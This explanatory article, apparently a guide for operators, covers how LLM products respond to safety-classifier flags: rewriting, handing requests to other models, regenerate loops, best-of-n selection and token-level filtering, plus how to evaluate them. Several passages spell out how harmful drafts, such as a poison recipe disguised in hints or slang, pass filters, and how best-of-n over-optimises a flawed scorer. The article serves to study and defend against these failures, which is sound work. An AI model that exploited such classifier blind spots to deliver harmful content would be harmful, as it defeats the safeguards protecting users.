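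The evidence that the rewrites were safe comes from people who read 117 replacements and found no harmful text. That result is compatible with a true rate of harmful rewrites of up to about 2.5%. The ToxicChat evidence is weaker because it relies on an automatic judge that nobody had validated on answers. An operator needs a judge other than the filter, such as people reading a random sample, to find out whether its own rewrites are safe. The same applies to a system that keeps sampling answers from the generator until one passes the filter.

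Agreement with the filter includes agreement with its false positives. On ToxicChat, the filter rejected 28 of the replacements, and 15 of these were for harmless prompts.

### Training the generator to leave out the harm

Safe-completion training, the subject of *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), has the same aim as rewriting but trains the generator itself. As Hu and colleagues describe it, this training teaches the model to fulfil the harmless part of a request and withhold the harmful detail, where older training would have led it to refuse the whole request. Asked for the poisoner's confession, such a model would ideally write the scene without the recipe on its first attempt.

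This avoids the delay of a second model, and it can prevent harmful answers that the filter would have missed. But the operator can't adjust the training or easily tell what the model left out. With external rewriting, the operator can compare the original answer with the rewritten one, which is how Hu and colleagues noticed the missing crisis resources.

Using both methods can make good answers worse. A careful answer to a dangerous request still discusses a dangerous subject, so an output filter may flag it and a rewriter may then make it vaguer. Most of the flagged answers in Microsoft's test were already harmless, so the rewriter was mainly handling answers the filter had flagged by mistake. An operator whose generator already handles harmful requests well may gain more from a more accurate filter than from a better rewriter.

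### Handing the request to another model

Instead of rewriting the answer, a system can hand the request to a different model. This makes sense when the danger comes from the first model's abilities, as with finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. A weaker model can still help with ordinary security work but is less useful to an attacker. A hand-over helps much less with requests for insults or information about a well-known poison, because a weaker model can provide those too. In such cases, the result depends on the second model's trained refusals and its own filters.

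According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, classifiers checked use of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model the company released in February 2026, for suspicious activity and automatically sent high-risk traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2. OpenAI expected this to affect "a very small portion of traffic". At first, only a test version of its command-line tool notified users of the switch, although its API request logs showed which model had answered.

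OpenAI explained in June 2026 that a flagged request to GPT-5.6 waits for an additional automatic check, after which the user receives either the answer or the message "This content can't be shown". OpenAI says this control won't silently switch models. Where the option appears, the user can choose to retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, which is faster but less capable. After many risky requests from one account, the checks may run for a time on everything the user asks the larger GPT-5.6 models.

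Anthropic's own apps switch models automatically after a flag. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic sent flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to Claude Opus 4.8, along with suspected attempts at distillation (training another model on a model's answers to copy its abilities). Anthropic called this "a far better experience than an outright refusal". It reported that Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks, because the classifiers sent so many of them to Opus 4.8.

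After a switch, the user sees a notice and a label naming the model that answered, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. The conversation then stays with the Opus model unless the user switches back. If users turn automatic switching off, a flagged request pauses the conversation until they edit the request or choose another model. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a novelist's conversation could be moved off Fable because of a web page the model opened during research.

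Anthropic doesn't pass every kind of flagged request to another model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 outright block attempts to extract their internal reasoning.

### How often hand-overs happen

At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic reported that its safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. A session can contain many requests, so this isn't the share of requests that went to another model. Rates also vary widely between users, and Anthropic warned people doing cybersecurity work to expect high ones.

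Biologists saw the most hand-overs at first. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company deliberately launched with almost all biology queries blocked, because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months. A false positive does less harm when the request is handed over, so hand-overs can justify a stricter filter, as rewriting can. In August 2026 Anthropic retrained the classifier, which reduced biology hand-overs by about 85% in its own tests. Biology requests that are handed over now go to Opus 5. They still include requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic doesn't recommend Fable for professional biology research.

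Opus 5 has narrower safeguards, which Anthropic expected to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's, as quoted in Engadget's *Anthropic says Opus 5 can nearly match its top-performing model*. Both 85% figures are reductions measured by the company, not the current share of requests that another model answers.

A provider can lose customers even when the hand-over is visible. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), the founder of a company that routes requests between models said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions.

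### Who learns that the model has changed

For one category, requests for help with developing frontier language models, Fable 5's safeguards could weaken the answer, and Anthropic initially did not tell users when this happened. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. After an outcry, the company said it would make these safeguards visible and apologised for "the wrong tradeoff", according to Willison (2026), citing Wired.

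Users who see a block or a notice can reword the request, report a mistake or use another product. If the provider secretly weakens the answer instead, they may rely on it and have no reason to report a false positive. The provider then learns about fewer of its classifier's mistakes, so a low estimated rate of intervention isn't very reassuring.

Operators who use Claude through its API must set up any hand-over to a second model themselves. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* says that otherwise a flagged request returns a refusal with the success code 200, the same code as an ordinary answer. For most models that have these classifiers, the operator can let Anthropic choose the second model or name up to three models. The response identifies the model that answered, but the operator's product determines whether the user sees this.

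After a hand-over, Anthropic sends later requests in that conversation straight to the second model for about an hour, provided those requests also allow hand-overs. A single false positive can therefore affect several later requests. If the classifier stops a streamed answer midway, the second model continues from the text already shown, so the novelist may read a scene that two models wrote. If the second model is overloaded, the refusal stands, so the operator needs enough capacity on both models.

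Anthropic also charges for some refusals that arrive before any output. It charges in categories where it measures few false positives, such as biology, but not for cybersecurity, where harmless work may trigger the classifier more often. An operator that hands flagged requests over to a second model also pays for that model's answer.

Hand-overs can also distort tests of the first model. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, recorded the switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log event rather than in the answer. To measure Fable 5's own performance, evaluators had to search the logs and separate out the tasks Opus had answered.

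## Regenerating until an answer passes

A system can also respond to a flag by discarding the answer and asking the same model for another, until an answer passes or the system reaches a limit. This regenerate loop is easy to build because it needs no rewriter or second model. It works because a language model samples its words partly at random, so the same request usually produces a different draft each time. With the loop, users get answers to many harmless requests that a hard block would leave unanswered. But on requests that mostly lead to harmful drafts, the loop can show users several times as much harmful content as a block would.

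### What the loop produces

Suppose a novelist asks the crime-fiction assistant for the poisoner's confession. With invented numbers, the model's drafts and the loop's answers might look like this:

| Kind of draft | Share of drafts | Filter | Share of answers shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confession with no method | 50% | passes | 62.5% |
| Confession that names the poison | 25% | passes | 31.25% |
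| Bloody flashback | 15% | flagged | 0% |
| Working recipe in numbered steps | 5% | flagged | 0% |
| Working recipe told in hints | 5% | passes | 6.25% |

The filter accepts a fraction a = 0.8 of these drafts. If the model writes a particular acceptable draft with probability p, the user receives it on the first try with that probability. The probability of receiving it on the second try is (1 − a) × p, because the filter must reject the first draft, and on the third it is (1 − a)² × p. Over all tries, these probabilities add up to p / a. The loop therefore samples from the model's own distribution, restricted to accepted drafts and rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Every accepted draft becomes 1.25 times as likely, so the proportions among them stay the same.

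An answer takes 1/a drafts on average, which is 1.25 here and would be 10 if the filter accepted a tenth of the drafts.

The usual measure of how far the loop moves from the original model is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the average log ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one, taken over answers drawn from the new distribution. The loop multiplies the probability of every answer it can return by 1/a, where a is the fraction of drafts the filter accepts, so the divergence is log(1/a). With natural logarithms, that is 0.22 when the filter accepts 80% of drafts and 2.3 when it accepts 10%.

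Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) prove in *THINKSAFE* that no other way of producing only accepted answers stays closer to the original model by this measure. For any distribution r that contains only accepted answers, the divergence from the model equals log(1/a) plus r's divergence from the loop's distribution. That last term is never negative, and it is zero only when r is the loop's distribution. Lee and colleagues use the result to select training data, but it also applies to answers shown to users. They also show that if people rate answers from 0 to 1 on any quality, the loop can't change the average rating by more than 1 − a, which is 0.2 in the example.

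So the loop preserves the model's style and habits as well as any method can while satisfying the filter. But it also carries through the filter's mistakes. The recipe told in hints passes, so it appears 6.25% of the time, compared with 5% under a hard block. The share of every other accepted draft rises by the same proportion.

### Why the loop can show more harm than a block

For a single prompt, let h be the share of drafts that are harmful, m the share of harmful drafts that pass the filter, and f the share of harmless drafts that the filter wrongly flags. The acceptance rate is then

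a = hm + (1 − h)(1 − f)

With a hard block after one draft, the user sees a harmful answer with probability hm. With a loop that continues until something passes, the probability is hm / a. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for a limited number of drafts. It describes the chance of getting a correct answer from an imperfect checker, but it works equally well for harmful answers. With at most N drafts, the chance of showing harm is

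(hm / a) × (1 − (1 − a)^N)

Here are the results for two prompts and a filter that misses 5% of harmful drafts and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones:

| | Mostly harmful drafts (h = 0.9) | Ordinary prompt (h = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts accepted | 14.3% | 97.1% |
| Harm shown with no filter | 90% | 1% |
| Harm shown with a hard block | 4.5% | 0.050% |
| Harm shown with up to three drafts | 11.7% | 0.052% |
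| Harm shown with no limit | 31.5% | 0.052% |

For the ordinary prompt, blocking and regenerating show users nearly the same amount of harm, because nearly every first draft passes. For the other prompt, the filter flags 86% of drafts, so the system often has to regenerate until one passes, and nearly a third of the drafts that pass are harmful. Regenerating still shows much less harm than using no filter, and it will reduce harm with any filter that passes a smaller share of harmful drafts than of harmless ones.

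The 4.5% figure for blocking applies only if the user gives up after one block, because resubmitting the request repeats the same loop manually.

The formula also assumes that the drafts are independent once the prompt is fixed. That is true if the system sends the model exactly the same input each time. If it adds a note that the last draft was flagged, h may rise or fall from one draft to the next.

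### When to stop

The effect of a limit depends on how concentrated the harmful drafts are, so an operator can't choose one from their average share alone. The crime-fiction assistant produces 500 harmful drafts a day. Suppose they all come from 556 requests that produce a harmful draft 90% of the time, and that the other 99,444 requests never do. The 2024 paper *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* similarly divides tasks into easy and hard groups, each with its own rejection rate.

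With the strict setting, which misses 5% of harmful drafts and wrongly flags 3% of harmless ones, the daily results are:

| Most drafts allowed | Harmful answers shown | Harmless answers shown | Extra harmless answers for each extra harmful one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (hard block) | 25 | 96,515 | n/a |
| 2 | 46 | 99,455 | about 140 |
| 3 | 65 | 99,582 | about 7 |
| No limit | 176 | 99,824 | about 2 |

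An operator who considers showing a harmful answer 20 times as bad as losing a harmless one should use the strict filter, allow two drafts, and then block. This shows fewer harmful answers and more harmless ones than the loose filter with a hard block, which shows 150 harmful answers and about 99,300 harmless ones. Without a limit on drafts, however, the strict filter shows more harmful answers than the loose filter with a hard block.

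A third draft is much less worthwhile than a second because each flag is evidence that the request is dangerous. Of the 3,460 requests whose first draft is flagged, only 14% are dangerous, and most of the rest are worth another try. Of the 499 flagged twice, 82% are dangerous, so further drafts mostly give dangerous requests more chances to pass.

The same reasoning supports a stricter threshold for second drafts, because about 12% of them are harmful, compared with 0.5% of first drafts. If the score reflects only the draft's wording, text that was acceptable as a first draft may be too risky as a second.

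If the harmful drafts were instead spread evenly, so that every request had a 0.5% chance of producing one, the strict filter would let through 26 harmful answers a day with no limit on drafts, against 25 with a hard block, so a limit would hardly matter for safety. False positives can be concentrated too. Suppose they all came from requests for violent scenes, and the filter wrongly flagged half the harmless drafts for those requests. A second draft would recover only about half of the lost turns, but a third and fourth would still be worthwhile, so the operator with a cost ratio of 20 should allow four drafts.

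Iyengar's data on mathematics problems shows how uneven real prompts can be. On average, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves a problem in 27% of its attempts. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would solve about 96% of them. The measured rates for individual problems imply only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128. Harmful drafts may not follow the same pattern, but an operator who assumes that every prompt is average could make a similarly large error.

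The operator can measure the concentration by generating several drafts for each request in a sample that includes flagged requests, then having people label the drafts. Iyengar typically uses 8 to 64 attempts per task. On mathematics, science and coding problems, a planner based on such samples came within 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight, while every fixed rule in the comparison lost at least 2.5 points in some setting. None of these tests involved a safety filter.

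An operator without such a sample can use a simpler guarantee. Each draft has a probability hm of being harmful and passing, so allowing up to N drafts gives at most N times the Harmful Exposure of a hard block. If a hard block gives a Harmful Exposure of 0.025% and the operator's ceiling is 0.1%, the operator can allow up to four drafts without exceeding that ceiling, however the harmful drafts are distributed.

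An operator can also generate the drafts in parallel. When an operator requests several completions, Microsoft's service returns all but the flagged ones. Software that requests three completions and shows the first one that passes gets the same results as a loop limited to three drafts. The user waits for only one round, but the model writes three drafts for every request, including the large majority whose first draft would have passed.

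Letting the user pick from all the drafts that pass is slightly riskier than showing only one. For the prompt with h = 0.9, the chance that at least one of three drafts is both harmful and accepted is 12.9%, compared with 11.7% when the system shows a single draft. The operator's software should identify flagged completions by the stop reason the service returns, not by empty text, because the service occasionally returns part of a long flagged completion.

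### Mistakes that no longer show up

In the poisoner example, 15% of the drafts contain a bloody flashback, which is harmless by the assistant's standard. A hard block would replace each of these drafts with an error message. With the loop, the novelist gets a tamer confession and may conclude that the model doesn't write violent flashbacks.

The loop discards every harmless draft that the filter flags for resembling a harmful one. This matters little for ordinary requests. But if the filter accepts only 20% of the drafts for a hard-boiled thriller scene, the scenes that reach the user may be very different from what the model would normally write. As with vague rewrites, the change won't show up in Usefulness.

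The operator also loses information. Under the strict setting, allowing one retry cuts blocked turns from 3,460 a day to 499 and raises the share of correct blocks from 14% to about 82%. The filter still wrongly flags 2,985 harmless first drafts a day, but a dashboard that counts only blocks would make it appear to have become far more accurate.

To see these errors, the operator has to log the score of every discarded draft and have people read a sample. The logs also show which requests use the most drafts. With no limit on drafts, the 556 dangerous requests would need an average of about seven each, so requests that keep failing are worth reviewing to save compute as well as for safety.

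### Choosing the lowest-scoring draft

A system can instead generate n drafts and show the one with the lowest harm score. Researchers call this best-of-n sampling. They mostly study it with a reward model, which scores how good an answer is, and pick the answer with the highest score.

This seems safer than taking the first draft that passes, but it changes the model's output more. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that the KL divergence from the original model is at most

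log n − (n − 1)/n

Earlier papers had treated this as the exact value. It is 0.19 for two drafts, 1.84 for 16 and 3.17 for 64. For an ordinary prompt with a 97% acceptance rate, the regenerate loop has a divergence of only 0.03, even with no limit on the number of drafts.

The actual divergence can be well below the bound. In an example from Beirami and colleagues, a model gives one of two equally likely answers, and one scores better than the other. The divergence never exceeds log 2 for any n, which equals the loop's log(1/a) at an acceptance rate of 0.5. If a classifier only reports pass or fail, best-of-n can't improve on a draft that passes, but with a fine-grained score it continues to select for lower scores among passing drafts.

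The draft with the lowest score may be one the classifier has misjudged. Suppose 50% of the drafts for a prompt are harmless and pass, 49% are plainly harmful and flagged, and 1% contain a harmful recipe disguised so well that they get the lowest scores. The regenerate loop shows the disguised recipe in 1 of every 51 answers, or about 2%. Best-of-n picks the lowest-scoring draft, so it shows the recipe whenever it appears among the n drafts, which happens 15% of the time with 16 drafts and 47% with 64.

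Best-of-n does better than the loop if the lowest-scoring drafts are the safest. Iyengar makes the general point that accepting any passing draft gives the average accuracy of all accepted drafts, while best-of-n depends more and more on accuracy at the extreme end of the scores as n grows. Moderation classifiers are usually judged on how well they separate texts around a threshold, which gives little evidence of their accuracy at that extreme.

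Generating many answers and choosing the highest-rated one can sharply reduce accuracy on reasoning tasks. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) generated up to 512 answers per question with a small Llama model and picked the one that a reward model rated highest. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 answers. On BigBench-Hard, a set of harder reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. As the number of answers grew, the selection increasingly favoured unusual ones that the reward model overrated.

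Yu and colleagues' remedy is to lower the scores of unfamiliar answers. They train a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. When its prediction is far off, the answer is probably unlike the ones on which the reward model is reliable. Subtracting a penalty based on this error kept GSM8K accuracy at 81.1% with 512 answers to choose from. On BigBench-Hard, accuracy still fell to 11.0%, whereas choosing by familiarity alone gave 22.1%, so using the reward model made the choices worse on that benchmark. A moderation system could similarly raise the risk scores of unfamiliar drafts, although Yu and colleagues didn't test a safety filter.

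The size of the loss depends on the scorer's errors. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) includes a constructed case in which the loss is at least proportional to the scorer's typical error times the square root of the number of drafts. Quadrupling the number of drafts therefore doubles this minimum loss. This is a worst case, so it doesn't predict what happens with a particular classifier.

An operator using best-of-n has to find out when more drafts stop helping. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) compare the problem to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item. They write that as n grows, true quality can keep rising, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. Their method, HedgeTune, finds the best n from a sample of answers that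 have both the ordinary score and a more trustworthy one, such as a rating from a stronger model.

The method relies on a theorem that true quality has at most one turning point as n increases. Khalaf and colleagues state it for any bounded measure of quality, but it seems to need a further condition. If quality rises and falls several times as the score increases, average quality can also have more than one turning point as n increases. An operator should therefore test several values of n beyond an apparent peak, and test risky prompts separately, because an average over all traffic could hide a rise in harm on those few requests.

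### Filtering while the model writes

A regenerate loop discards a whole draft because of one bad passage. A filter can instead act on each token as the model writes. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) uses a small classifier to estimate the probability that the finished answer will be safe, given the prompt and the text so far. Unlike with a harm score, low values indicate danger. If a proposed token would bring the estimate below a threshold c, the system rejects it and draws another.

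Each step performs the same operation as the regenerate loop. The system restricts the model to acceptable tokens and rescales their probabilities, which gives the acceptable distribution closest in KL divergence to the model's original distribution for that step. If the confession is turning into a recipe, the system can redirect it after a few words and keep the rest of the scene.

The method comes with a bound on how often it interferes with answers that would have been safe anyway. For a prompt whose answers are safe with probability p, at most this share of the safe answers is affected:

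(c / (1 − c)) × ((1 − p) / p)

The proof treats the odds of harm like a gambler's money in a fair game. If the estimates are exact, then among answers that end up safe, the odds don't tend to rise or fall as the text gets longer. A gambler who can't go into debt has at most a one in k chance of ever multiplying the starting money by k, and a safe answer is likewise unlikely to look very dangerous partway through. With p = 0.99, the bound is about 1% for a threshold of 0.5 and 9% for a threshold of 0.9. With p = 0.1, it exceeds 100% even at 0.5, so it guarantees nothing for the prompts that matter most.

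A real classifier's estimates aren't exact, so the guarantee doesn't hold. Einbinder and colleagues therefore choose the threshold on a set of known safe answers, so that the filter interferes with no more than a chosen share of them. In one comparison, the method raised the share of harmless answers from 84% to 93.5% on one dataset, from 76% to 93.5% on another and from 86% to 92.5% on a third. An older method, which favours safer tokens without excluding any, reached 90.5%, 79.5% and 88.5% on the same datasets.

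The settings that produced those gains allowed the filter to change between 45% and 85% of answers that were already safe, although a change can be as small as one token. The same Llama model labelled the classifier's training data and judged the final answers, so the results partly measure agreement with that model and are weaker evidence of safety than they appear.

The small classifier reads the model's internal activations, so an operator who reaches the model only through a commercial service can't add it. The method also never blocks an answer. If every candidate token in a batch fails, the system uses the one with the highest estimate and continues, so a product that uses this method still needs an output filter that can withhold the finished answer.

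### How far filtering can reduce harm

With an unlimited regenerate loop, the share of harmful answers settles at hm / a. Better detection can reduce that share, but further drafts can't. Suppose three classifiers, each with the error rates used for the prompt with h = 0.9, check every draft, and a draft needs two votes to pass. If their errors were independent, the share of harmful answers would fall from 31.5% to about 6%.

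But classifiers tend to make the same mistakes. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems were each accepted by at least six of eight language models acting as judges. Voting makes the accepted answers worse, on average, if it raises the acceptance rate of bad answers by a larger factor than that of good ones. This happened with real judges on the mathematics problems but not on a set of science questions.

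Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) argue for a more general limit in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*. They claim that if safety training makes a model's harmful outputs less likely but never impossible, and a filter can query the model only a fixed number of times per prompt before selecting an output, the rate of harmful answers always stays above some positive minimum.

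The claim assumes that the filter must return something the model wrote. A hard block avoids the problem by returning a fixed, harmless message instead. The claim also assumes that every output has a nonzero probability, but many systems never sample the least likely tokens, so some outputs can't occur.

Even for filters that must return a draft, the minimum failure rate could be too small to matter. A perfect classifier choosing among several drafts fails only if all of them are harmful. For a prompt with h = 0.9, that happens 18.5% of the time with 16 drafts and 0.12% with 64. Only the classifier's mistakes can create a minimum that more drafts can't lower.

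Dutt and colleagues offer two theorems about such mistakes, with sketches of the proofs. The first shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a model could exist whose harmful outputs can be recognised only with a secret key, so no efficient filter without the key could remove them. Ordinary harmful text doesn't depend on a secret key, however. The second theorem gives a minimum that shrinks towards zero as the number of queries grows, so it limits only how fast a filter can improve.

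Their experiments don't establish one either. Filters chose from up to 64 drafts written in response to adversarial prompts, and these are the harm rates for the filter that picked the lowest-scoring draft:

| Generator | 1 draft | 16 drafts | 64 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 42% | 28% | 26% |
| Nemotron-Super, 70 billion | 31% | 18% | 15% |
| Nemotron-3-Super, 120 billion | 24% | 12% | 9% |

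Dutt and colleagues interpret these rates as levelling off above zero, though they acknowledge that their figures aren't definitive lower bounds. All three rates were still falling between 16 and 64 drafts, and the largest model's fell by a quarter. Dutt and colleagues also used a keyword rule to identify harmful answers. If the rule mislabelled some harmless answers as harmful, the measured rate would stay above zero even if no harmful answers remained. The filters had to return a draft every time, so letting them block when every draft looked dangerous could only have lowered these rates.

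## Testing the whole system and monitoring it in use

To find out how a chosen classifier, threshold, placement and response to flags will work together with real users, an operator can score real traffic, have people label a sample of it, and calculate Usefulness and Harmful Exposure for each setting under consideration.

### A trial in annotate mode

In annotate mode, the system records the request, answer and score for every turn. People then label a sample of turns, judging whether each answer is harmful and whether it is relevant. The sample includes turns the classifier didn't flag, because only those can reveal what it missed. Hu and colleagues rated relevance from 1 to 3. An answer got 3 if it dealt thoroughly with the request, 2 if it dealt with part of it, and 1 if it was unrelated or a stock refusal. They counted ratings of 2 and 3 as relevant.

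One labelled random sample is enough to compare every threshold. At a threshold of 0.3, the system would have shown the answers that scored below 0.3. The operator counts the harmful and useful answers among these to get Harmful Exposure and Usefulness. The operator then repeats the count for 0.4, 0.5 and so on without new labels, and chooses a threshold using a ceiling or a cost ratio. A setting that rewrites or regenerates answers needs its own run, because the trial produced only the original answers.

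When an operator tries many settings on one sample, the best setting's score overstates its performance, because it probably owes some of that score to luck. The operator should therefore set some labelled turns aside and measure the chosen setting on those.

The trial itself can do harm, because with no filter the crime-fiction assistant shows 500 harmful answers a day, or 3,500 in a week. The operator can more safely leave the current filter on and score the same answers with the candidate settings in the background. This works well for output filters, because the operator can log the answers they block. When an input filter blocks a request, there is no answer to label, so the operator has to generate one privately.

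### Why accuracy misleads

Researchers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy on labelled texts. Here is how the assistant's settings compare on that measure and on two others:

| | No filter | Loose | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier accuracy | 99.5% | 99.65% | 96.99% |
| Harmful answers shown a day | 500 | 150 | 25 |
| Harm per shown answer | 0.5% | 0.15% | 0.026% |

Having no filter at all scores higher on accuracy than the strict setting. Accuracy counts wrongly blocking a murder scene and letting through a recipe for poison as one error each, and there are far more murder scenes than poison recipes. It also leaves out what the generator would have written and what happens after a flag. That is why Microsoft's input filter could halve Usefulness in the main test by Hu and colleagues even though most of its flags were correct.

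An operator can reduce harm per shown answer simply by blocking more. Suppose another setting shows only the 10,000 lowest-scoring answers, one of which is harmful. Its rate is 0.01%, less than half that of the strict setting, but nine in ten requests get no answer. Hu and colleagues prefer Harmful Exposure for this reason. It also falls when a system blocks more, though, even if the system chooses which answers to block at random, so neither measure means much without Usefulness.

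The share of shown answers that are harmful can also change while the number of harmful answers stays the same. In the same test, rewriting flagged answers lowered the share from 2.65% to 2.41% only because the 117 rewrites increased the number of answers shown. The same 30 harmful answers still reached users.

### When the sample contains nothing harmful

Misses are hard to count because they are rare. If a share p of unflagged answers is harmful, the chance that n randomly chosen ones include no harmful answer is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

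p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

If a sample of 3,000 answers contains no harmful ones, the upper bound on the harmful rate is 0.1%. The strict setting passes 96,540 answers a day, so this result is consistent with nearly 100 harmful answers a day. The true number in the example is 25 a day, and at that rate a sample of 3,000 would contain no harmful answers 46% of the time.

Lowering the bound to 25 harmful answers a day would take about 11,600 labeled answers with none harmful. But if the true number is 25 a day, a sample that large should contain about three harmful answers. An operator can usually prove only a limit well above the real rate, so it may be unable to demonstrate a tight limit it has promised a regulator. Labeling even 3,000 answers takes 100 hours at two minutes each.

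Reviewers also make mistakes. If they mislabel one in 500 harmless answers as harmful, 3,000 answers will produce about six false alarms, more than the four or five real misses expected under the loose setting. A second person should therefore check every answer that a reviewer labels harmful. Hu and colleagues had two people independently label 571 of their 1,250 conversations and brought in two more reviewers to settle disagreements. One of the original two then labelled the rest using the refined guidance.

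The formula also assumes that the turns are sampled independently. Three thousand turns from 50 novelists provide little information about other users, so the sample should cover many users and several weeks.

### Sampling near the threshold

As in recalibration, labelling answers that score near the threshold turns up more harmful ones. Suppose the operator runs the loose setting and labels 3,000 of the answers it shows, split by score:

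| Score | Answers a day | Labelled | Harmful found | Each stands for | Estimated harmful a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between the strict and loose thresholds | 2,911 | 800 | 34 | 3.64 answers | 124 |
| Below the strict threshold | 96,540 | 2,200 | 1 | 43.9 answers | 44 |

The weight in the fifth column is the number of answers in the group divided by the number labelled. Adding up the weights of the harmful answers gives an estimate of 168 harmful answers a day, when the true number is 150. Without weights, 35 harmful answers in 3,000 would give a rate of 1.2%, or about 1,160 a day.

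The standard error of this estimate (the typical size of its chance error) is about 38 answers a day. A simple random sample of 3,000 would have one of about 70, and would need roughly 10,500 labels to do as well. The most efficient split gives each group labels in proportion to

group size × √(p(1 − p))

where p is the group's share of harmful answers, guessed from a small pilot. Here that puts a little over a quarter of the labels near the threshold.

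The operator needs to have reviewers label a large sample of low-scoring answers, even though reviewers find more harmful ones among the higher scores. If they labelled only 100 low-scoring answers and found nothing harmful, up to about 2,850 harmful answers a day could still be getting through. The low-scoring answers include the classifier's most confident mistakes, such as a harmful recipe told in slang.

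The operator can treat the 549 flagged answers as another group and label 200 of them, counting each as about 2.7 answers. The labels show roughly how many harmless scenes the filter blocks, which completes the estimate of Usefulness.

### A replay of live traffic

Privacy rules can rule out human labels altogether, which is why the production replay by Hu and colleagues relied on an automatic grader. For its 150,454 inputs, the published rates imply these counts:

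| | Input and output filters | Output filter only |
|---|---|---|
| Turns blocked | 224 | 172 |
| Blocked turns with harmless prompts | 178 | 140 |
| Harmful answers shown | 118 | 120 |

The number of blocked turns is reliable because it needs no labels. Hu and colleagues describe the replay as supporting the direction of their benchmark results, but blocks and false positives were bound to fall because removing a filter can't block anything extra. The useful result is the size of the change, which was 52 turns in 150,000 when the input filter was removed.

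The harm figures are much less reliable. A grader that wrongly marked 0.08% of harmless answers as harmful would report about 120 harmful answers in traffic that contained none. The grader used on ToxicChat wrongly marked as toxic about 2.6% of the prompts that people had labelled non-toxic. Ordinary production traffic may well be easier to grade, but no one has checked. The count also leaves out any harmful answers the grader didn't recognise, and the replay can't measure Usefulness without relevance labels.

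A grader can agree with human labels without showing that it can detect harm. At the medium threshold, Microsoft's internal grader agreed with people on all 117 rewritten answers, but people had judged every one of them harmless. A grader that always answered "harmless" would have agreed just as often.

If reviewers are allowed to read some of the traffic, an operator can use the grader to choose which answers they label. They label many of the answers the grader flags as harmful and a random sample of the rest, weighted as before. The grader's mistakes then make the estimate less precise but don't bias it.

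### Errors that fall on particular groups

A filter that performs well on average can still perform badly for some users. For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent over five million queries to moderation services from OpenAI, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Perspective API between March and August 2024. The Amazon, Google and Microsoft services were separate products from the filters these companies attach to language models, and all five services may have changed since.

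On a set of mostly machine-written texts, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 texts about Jewish people. Half of the 400 were harmless, so at least 185 of those flags were wrong. A different threshold would hardly have helped, because when researchers mixed these texts with others from the set, the service scored a hateful text above a harmless one only 49% of the time, no better than guessing.

Perspective API had the opposite problem on that set. It missed 75% of hateful texts and wrongly flagged only 1% of harmless ones. It ranked a hateful text above a harmless one 83% of the time, so a lower threshold would have caught much more. But on a set of short, explicit posts, it already wrongly flagged 42% of harmless texts, and a lower threshold could only have raised that rate.

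Hartmann and colleagues also replaced the word for one group with the word for another in otherwise identical sentences. The word "gay" raised scores by 0.24 on average compared with its majority counterpart. An operator can run this test without labels by taking harmless scenes from the crime-fiction assistant and changing only the detective's religion or sexuality. If a scene scored 0.35 with one detective and 0.59 with another, a threshold of 0.5 would block only the second version.

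Such audits depend on their labels, which can be wrong. Two of the researchers read about 2,000 of the apparent errors. They judged 2% to 13% of the false positives to be hateful after all and 7% to 12% of the misses to be harmless, depending on the service.

In *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, Achara and Chhabra (2025) found Google's service the fairest of the four they tested, which seems to contradict the audit. They measured fairness by demographic parity, which compares the share of comments flagged for a minority group with the share for the majority, whether or not the flags are correct. A coin flip scores almost perfectly on this measure, and they used one as their baseline for fairness. Google's service also flagged far more than the others, and a filter that flags nearly everything can show only a small gap between groups. An operator should instead compare each group's false positive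 rate on harmless texts and miss rate on harmful ones.

Moving the threshold can widen or narrow the gap between how often a filter flags comments about different groups. When Achara and Chhabra raised it from 0.5 to 0.7, Perspective API became fairer and Google's service less fair. They show this only in a plot and left OpenAI's service out of this test. As a hypothetical example, if a filter flags 95% of comments about one group and 90% about another, a higher threshold might reduce these rates to 70% and 50%, widening the gap from 5 points to 20. If the rates start at 40% and 25%, the same change might reduce them to 10% and 8%, narrowing the gap from 15 points to 2.

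Gaps can also change when a comment mentions more than one group. In OpenAI's service, the ethnicity gap was 5.1 points for comments that mentioned ethnicity alone and 10.4 for comments that also mentioned gender. The gender gap was 7.4 points for comments that mentioned gender alone and 3.5 for comments that mentioned both.

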